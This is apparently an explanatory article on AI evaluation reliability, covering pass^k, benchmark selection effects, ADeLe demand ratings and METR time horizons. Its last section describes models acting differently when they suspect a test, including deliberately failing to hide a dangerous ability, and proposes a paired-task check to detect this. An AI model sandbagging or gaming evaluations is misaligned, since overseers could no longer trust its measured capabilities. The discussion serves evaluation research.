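Two models with the same accuracy can have different pass^k scores. Suppose model C solves each problem in 97% of attempts. Model D solves 95% of the problems on every attempt and the other 5% in 40% of attempts.

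| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4 | Almost 100% | 99.4% |
| pass^4 | 89% | 95% |

To estimate the two measures, an evaluator runs each problem *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and averages these values over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If a model succeeds in five of six attempts, pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

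*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) scored programs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits programming because running tests can pick out an attempt that works. Other attempts don't help a customer whose booking an agent has cancelled by mistake, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of completing each task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed many tasks almost every time.

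### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, applied both measures to questions meant to be easy for people. It has 544 prompts, and 58% of them include an image. One has an image of a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change details but not the kind of task. The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, needed no expertise and would make a leading model's failure look absurd. Four people then tried each seed without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers dropped the family if fewer than three solved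 it. An audit of the remaining 251 families removed 115 for ambiguity, wrong reference answers and similar faults.

Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. Their strict measure, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 attempts at a family of four prompts, with four attempts per prompt. They calculate it by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 scores. If a model gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a family right, its accuracy is 96%, but its family pass^4 is only 33%.

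| Model | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

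The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The 12 best models also passed family pass@4, which requires only one success in 16 attempts, in nearly every family. Kelly and colleagues conclude that these models rarely fail because they lack the ability. But family pass@4 is very easy to pass. A model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth scores 100% on family pass@4 and 0% on family pass^4, although it is perfectly consistent on each prompt. The researchers themselves estimate that about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed in all six attempts.

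The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on single prompts is a better measure of how often a model fails problems it can solve. The gap is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Like model D's errors, Astra's are therefore concentrated in a few prompts. If Astra had failed every prompt equally often, its family pass^4 would have been about 70% instead of 92.4%.

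Different models often fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. On the family's other three prompts, the models made only 11 errors in 324 attempts. Variants in a family can therefore differ in difficulty for models even if they look equally hard to people.

Wrong reference answers could also make every good model fail the same prompt. Astra's pass@4 implies that it almost never solved about 11 of the 544 prompts, so even a few with wrong reference answers would matter. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged 3% of them possibly correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) corrected or removed faulty questions in 15 popular benchmarks, and leading models still failed some elementary word problems. This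 suggests that better reference answers would not remove all such failures.

The questions are harder for people than the exam's name suggests. People solved 90.8% of the final seeds, while 12 of the models scored higher than that on the whole exam. Only 63% of those seeds were solved by all four people. This suggests that people would also score well below 100% on a strict measure, though it is not a human pass^4, because it compares four people instead of one person's four attempts.

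### Errors in reading images

In about 73% of the wrong answers, the model misread an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). In another 8%, it answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, much as models did on Malek and colleagues' trivialised puzzles.

Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and no humans validated them. A second model agreed on 84% of the cases and attributed almost the same share to images. The totals also give more weight to models that fail more often. The four weakest models produced about half of all wrong answers, so the 73% is not reliable for the best models.

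### Why the rates do not describe easy questions in general

Selecting questions that models have failed raises the failure rate, sometimes greatly, as in the automated searches for failures. Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 easy questions, models have a 0.1% chance of failing each of 9,900 questions and a 30% chance of failing each of the other 100. The average failure rate is then 0.4%. If an evaluator tries each question 20 times, with five models making four attempts each, and keeps the questions with at least one failure, she will keep about 296. Models will fail these in about 10% of new attempts.

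Kelly and colleagues selected variants in a similar way, keeping only those that at least one of seven models had failed. They acknowledge that the exam is not a sample of everyday questions, but note that 16 of the 18 models tested came out after they had finished collecting prompts. Those models' failures therefore did not affect which prompts were first collected. But the tested models' outputs did inform the later audit and the choice of one variant to drop from each family. Unless the audit had flagged a variant, the researchers dropped the redundant one that models solved most often. New models may also share weaknesses with old ones, so the selection can still lower their scores.

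Choosing questions that existing models get wrong can also exaggerate the progress of later models. The researchers used GPT-5.5 and other models of its time to find such questions, which may explain some of the gap between GPT-5.5's score of 84.5% on single attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%.

### Was there ever a safe range of difficulty?

If a model never failed below some level of difficulty, users could trust it with easy questions and check only the hard ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a level in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, asking each question in 15 wordings. They scored each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it.

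The models did worse on questions that people considered harder, but they also failed some easy ones. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The researchers found no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely, except on science questions, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

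Newer models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. In a separate experiment, people often accepted such answers as correct, so human checking did not make up for the errors.

For some kinds of task, even the easiest questions may have been hard for people. The paper's three geography examples, including one about cities near Toronto, all score above 90 out of 100 for difficulty. A model's errors on such questions are weak evidence of whether it can be trusted with easy ones.

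The study excluded models that use tools or long reasoning. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar errors in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. These examples show that the errors still occurred, but not how often.

Current models come much closer to having a safe range, at least for text. On the mathematical and symbolic prompts in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on family pass^4, even though the researchers had chosen the prompts to make earlier models fail. But how easy people found a question was still a poor guide to whether models would answer it reliably. The 18 models averaged 89% on seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on seeds that only three had solved. This does not contradict the 2024 finding that harder questions produce more errors, because the exam covers a much narrower range of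 difficulty.

Proving that a range is safe would take far more questions. If a model solves all of *n* randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The exam has 160 mathematical and symbolic prompts, so a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of almost 2%. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 questions, a model would have to answer about 3,000 different questions without an error.

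### What more reasoning repairs

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at lower reasoning settings. The last two columns show family pass^4 for two groups of prompts.

| Model and reasoning setting | pass@4 | pass^4 | Mathematical and symbolic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 97.9% | 90.7% | 57.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.9% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 95.6% | 84.4% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
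| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 97.0% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 97.6% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 97.9% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 77.3% |

More reasoning mainly removed occasional errors. The share of prompts that Astra solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) stayed at 97.9%, while the share it solved in all four (pass^4) rose almost to the same level. Astra became reliable on prompts it had solved only sometimes, but it still could not solve the ones it had almost never solved.

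The benefit was much larger for mathematics and symbols than for images. Across the 18 models, it averaged 28.5 points for following strict constraints and 1.9 points for counting objects in pictures. One likely reason is that a model can check a calculation by writing out the steps, but a model that misreads a picture may keep reasoning from that mistake. The experiment did not test this explanation.

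Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall from its highest reasoning setting. Its low setting already used 787 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 29 for Gemini 4 Carbon, so the two low settings were not equivalent. Most of the improvement from reasoning can come from the first thousand or so tokens. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on family pass^4 with no reasoning, 36.6% with about 1,000 tokens and 44.7% with about 3,500.

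The improvement is less clear on longer tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, running each task five times. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but reliability improved less than accuracy did. One of the paper's measures scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that never succeeds gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds 60% of the time gets 0.04. The score can therefore fall as an agent learns to do a task it used to fail, so a slow rise in the score does not necessarily mean slow progress.

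### When the strict measure matters

The average error rate is enough when each error does limited harm, separate from the harm done by other errors. A company that gives 1,000 different tasks to model C or model D should expect about 30 errors from either.

The average can also be enough when one error spoils a whole job. If a job consists of four different tasks chosen at random, C and D both have an 89% chance of getting all four right. Their chances differ only when the same task recurs, because D always succeeds on most tasks but often fails on a few. D's weak tasks are also easier to find in a trial. In four runs of one of these tasks, D will fail at least once 97% of the time, while C will fail at least once in four runs of any given task only 11% of the time.

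Pass^k therefore matters most when a model repeats the same task without supervision, and *k* should be roughly the number of runs between checks. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between helping a person and replacing one. A coding assistant that fails one time in ten can be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but a customer-service agent that fails as often may issue wrong refunds before anyone notices.

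Rare failures also matter when someone can keep trying until one occurs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a request 2% of the time, a single test will usually miss it, but a person who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting that answer at least once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that, among models with similar scores on an ordinary safety test, some failed up to twice as often as others under repeated sampling.

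## Can failure on a new problem be predicted?

Evaluators can predict whether a model will solve a new problem much more accurately than they could from its average score, as long as the problem is no harder than those they have already tested. Two methods do this without running the model on the new problem. ADeLe rates the problem on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, and predicts success from the model's results on problems that have already been rated. The time-horizon method rates the problem on a single measure, how long a person would need to solve it.

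### What makes a forecast good

A forecast here is a probability, such as a 70% chance that a model will solve a particular problem. Forecasts are calibrated if the model solves about 70% of the problems with a forecast of 70%, about 20% of those with a forecast of 20%, and so on. They discriminate well if the problems the model solves generally have higher forecasts than the ones it fails. The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, the chance that a random solved problem has a higher forecast than a random failed one.

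A calibrated forecast can still fail to identify which questions a model will get wrong. Models A and B from the first section both score 80%, but A's errors are all at levels 9 and 10, while B's are spread evenly over the ten levels. Forecasting an 80% chance of success on every question is perfectly calibrated for both models, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Knowing each question's level is enough to forecast A's results perfectly, but doesn't help forecast B's.

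The constant forecast also fails for A when the mix of levels changes, so researchers test a forecasting method on whole tasks or benchmarks that they left out when building it.

### How ADeLe rates a problem

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating problems. Each rubric describes one demand and its levels, from 0 (none) to 5 or above, with three example problems per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a problem harder without demanding more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the problem is to have appeared in books or on the internet. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need, so ten easy additions have more volume than one, even though the arithmetic is no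 harder.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options.

In a well-known psychology problem, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The researchers suggest that this may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Its volume is low, and its unguessability is about 50% because the story mentions only two places. Its atypicality should also be very low because the story is famous, so a model could solve it from memory. A forecast that ignored atypicality would be too pessimistic about the original story and too optimistic about an unfamiliar one with the same logic.

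GPT-4o rated 16,108 problems from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on each of the 18 demands. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each problem. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one demand, the researchers plot its accuracy at each level and fit a logistic curve. Its ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3, so it usually succeeds on problems at level 3 and usually fails at level 5. Repeating this for all 18 demands gives the model's ability profile.

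A profile can explain a predicted failure. Suppose a model's ability levels on four demands are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a problem requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second demand is two levels too low, and its surplus on the third doesn't make up for this.

Unlike a benchmark score, a model's ability does not depend on how many hard problems the test contains, because the curve uses the model's average score at each level. Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of the problems used for its science curve. If the test had included 500 copies of each level-5 problem, its score would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

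Unlike in item response theory, a model's measured ability also does not depend on which other models took the test. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) mention two earlier studies that looked for underlying abilities in the benchmark results of groups of models. One found three abilities and the other found one.

The curves do not fully separate one ability from another. For each curve, the researchers dropped every problem that had a higher level on another demand than on the one being measured, which left about 3,800 of the 16,108 problems for the natural sciences curve. But a problem at level 4 for science can still be at level 4 for logic, so a model that fails it may know the science and get the logic wrong.

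### How good are the forecasts?

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor takes a problem's 19 ratings and returns the probability that the model will solve it. They compared these predictors with others based on embeddings of the question text and with language models fine-tuned to make the same forecasts.

On new problems from benchmarks used in training, predictions based on the demand ratings distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternative and were considerably better calibrated. They did substantially better than the alternatives on tasks and benchmarks left out of training. A predictor trained on the question text can learn that a certain style of question is usually hard, but this stops working when the style changes. A rating of 4 for logical reasoning is intended to mean the same thing in every benchmark.

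*ADeLe*, an article by Microsoft, which did part of the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new problems. How good that is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model solves 85% of the problems, always predicting success would be right 85% of the time, so 88% is a small improvement, but it is a large one if the model solves only 60%.

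GPT-4o rated the problems, and it was also one of the models whose success the researchers predicted. It may rate problems as more demanding when it tends to get them wrong, which would improve predictions for GPT-4o more than for other models. But the predictions were similarly accurate for Llama-3.1-405B, so this is unlikely to explain most of the result.

### What the ratings show about benchmarks

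The ratings also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. TempReason and TruthQuest were each designed to test one ability, but they often placed high demands on others too, so a low score may not mean that a model lacks the intended ability. Other benchmarks, including Date Arithmetic and TimeQA, placed low demands on every ability, so they cannot distinguish between strong models. Most problems in the collection required neither spatial reasoning nor modelling of other minds.

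This helps explain why studies of reasoning disagree. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another, because the second requires more advanced logic, abstraction or specialist knowledge. Among the 15 models, larger models had more knowledge, while reasoning models were better at logic, abstraction and social inference.

### Time horizons

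METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a much simpler scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, most of which involve software. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *b* is the slope, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If *b* is 1, this is the Rasch model, with log₂ *h* as the ability and log₂ *t* as the difficulty.

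For a model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, a one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the model solves it 88% of the time. A 16-hour task is two doublings above, and the model solves it 12% of the time. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans, and the model may need much more or less time, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours.

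It also doesn't mean that the model is reliable on four-hour tasks. The same curve gives a success rate of 80% on tasks of about one and a half hours and 99% on ten-minute tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) found a similar gap in leading models of late 2025, whose horizon was about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%.

### Does human time predict what models find hard?

A scale based on human time could help predict failure across METR's tasks, which range from minutes or less to many hours, even though Kordi and colleagues found only weak links between human measures of difficulty and what models fail. Their comparisons were within single datasets, where problems are fairly similar. Human time could be a poor guide to which of two ten-minute tasks is harder for a model and still separate ten-minute tasks from ten-hour ones.

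Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found roughly this pattern in the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. He estimated from the data how difficulty for models rises with the time humans take, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His version also predicted results better on tasks held back from the fitting.

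The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, so if two people finish a task in three hours and a third gives up after eight, the task counts as three hours long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. If the times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between individual people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

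The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is expected, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, which does not change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if the errors depended on task length, for example if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

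ADeLe is less affected than time horizons by the mismatch between human and model difficulty. Only its volume rating is based on human time, and its predictor learns from each model's results how much each demand affects that model's success. If a model does well on long problems but badly on spatial ones, ADeLe's forecasts can reflect that, whereas a time horizon gives the same forecast for every one-hour task.

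### Beyond the hardest task

Forecasts get much worse once a model solves most of the hardest problems available. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems at level 4 on some ADeLe scale and 90% at level 5. A logistic curve through these two points crosses 50%, the model's estimated ability, at about level 7.9. If the true accuracy at level 5 is 92%, the crossing moves to level 9.9, and if it is 88%, to 7.1. An error of two percentage points, which is within sampling error for a few hundred problems, therefore changes the estimate by one or two levels. The rubrics also put everything from level 5 upwards into one category, so they do not define the levels these estimates refer to.

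METR has the same problem. Even after doubling the number in January 2026, it had only 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and it had measured human times for just five of them (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the specific number literally. By March, METR was warning that results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Fixing one mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

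The choice of curve matters at both ends of the range. Some researchers have suggested that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work in a task, as radioactive atoms have a constant risk of decay. Later analyses fitted a curve in which this risk falls as the task goes on. Here are forecasts from three curves with a horizon of four hours, using a typical value for the third:

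| Human time | Logistic, slope 1 | Constant risk | Falling risk (Weibull curve, shape 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 84% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 6% | 16% |
| 64 hours | 1.8% | under 0.01% | 0.8% |

A user who needs near-perfect results on ten-minute tasks would expect one failure in 100 from the first curve and seven from the third.

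Even a curve that fits well can mislead someone about why long tasks fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that results from tasks of different lengths cannot show how the risk of failure changes during a single task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent will complete 73% of one-hour tasks. If the same failure rate applied to every hour of every task, it would complete 0.6% of 16-hour tasks. It will instead complete 25%, nearly all of them the easier kind. The risk seems to fall with time only because the tasks differ. A user could make far better forecasts by finding out which kind of task she has.

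Longer tests help, but they are expensive, so they include few tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 software tasks that would take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours each, and every combination of agent and model attempts each task five times. The paper calculates its error bars as if these 100 attempts were independent, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points at 30% success. Because attempts at the same task are related, the true standard error could be as high as about 10 points.

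### Forecasting the next models

Extending the trend over time is a different kind of extrapolation, and so far its forecasts have mostly been too low. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to earlier models and compared it with eight later ones. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

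METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a 20% chance that the length would exceed 40 hours, or one work week. The comparison is rough because METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks.

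### Which tasks does the forecast cover?

A time horizon applies only to the collection of tasks it was measured on. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a 2025 METR analysis in which horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, though both were growing at similar rates. A model's time horizon on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to whether it will succeed at another.

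METR's November update also included work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models are improving at this too, as METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

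Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' use of AI. By his calculations, the horizon at 80% success was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's. The benchmark horizons for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long.

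Part of this gap may come from the measurements. Naam did not have METR horizons for these models, so he estimated them from a general index of AI capability. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which would sharply lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, the model with a four-hour horizon has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon drops from 92 minutes to 35. If more than 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% at any task length. Naam's factor of 33 is much larger than the drop in the 15% example, so either impossible tasks would have to be more common or real work must also be harder for models in other ways.

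Someone deciding whether to give a model a task will find the internal figures more relevant if her work resembles that of the companies' employees. METR's figures are better for comparing models, because every model attempts the same tasks.

### When a model suspects a test

Both methods assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the tests. If a model picks up signs that it is being tested, it may work more carefully than usual, so the forecasts overestimate how well it will do in use. It may also fail on purpose to hide a dangerous ability, which makes the forecasts too low. Problem ratings and human solving times can't reveal either behaviour, because the forecasts are based only on the model's test results.

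To check whether a model performs differently when it recognises a test, an evaluator could write each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as an invented company with placeholder names, and one that looks like ordinary work. This is a better check than comparing test results with real use, because real tasks differ from test tasks in many other ways. If a model solves 90% of 200 tasks in the first version and 80% of 200 separate, equally hard tasks in the second, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Equal results would be reassuring only if the model had failed to recognise the second version as a test.
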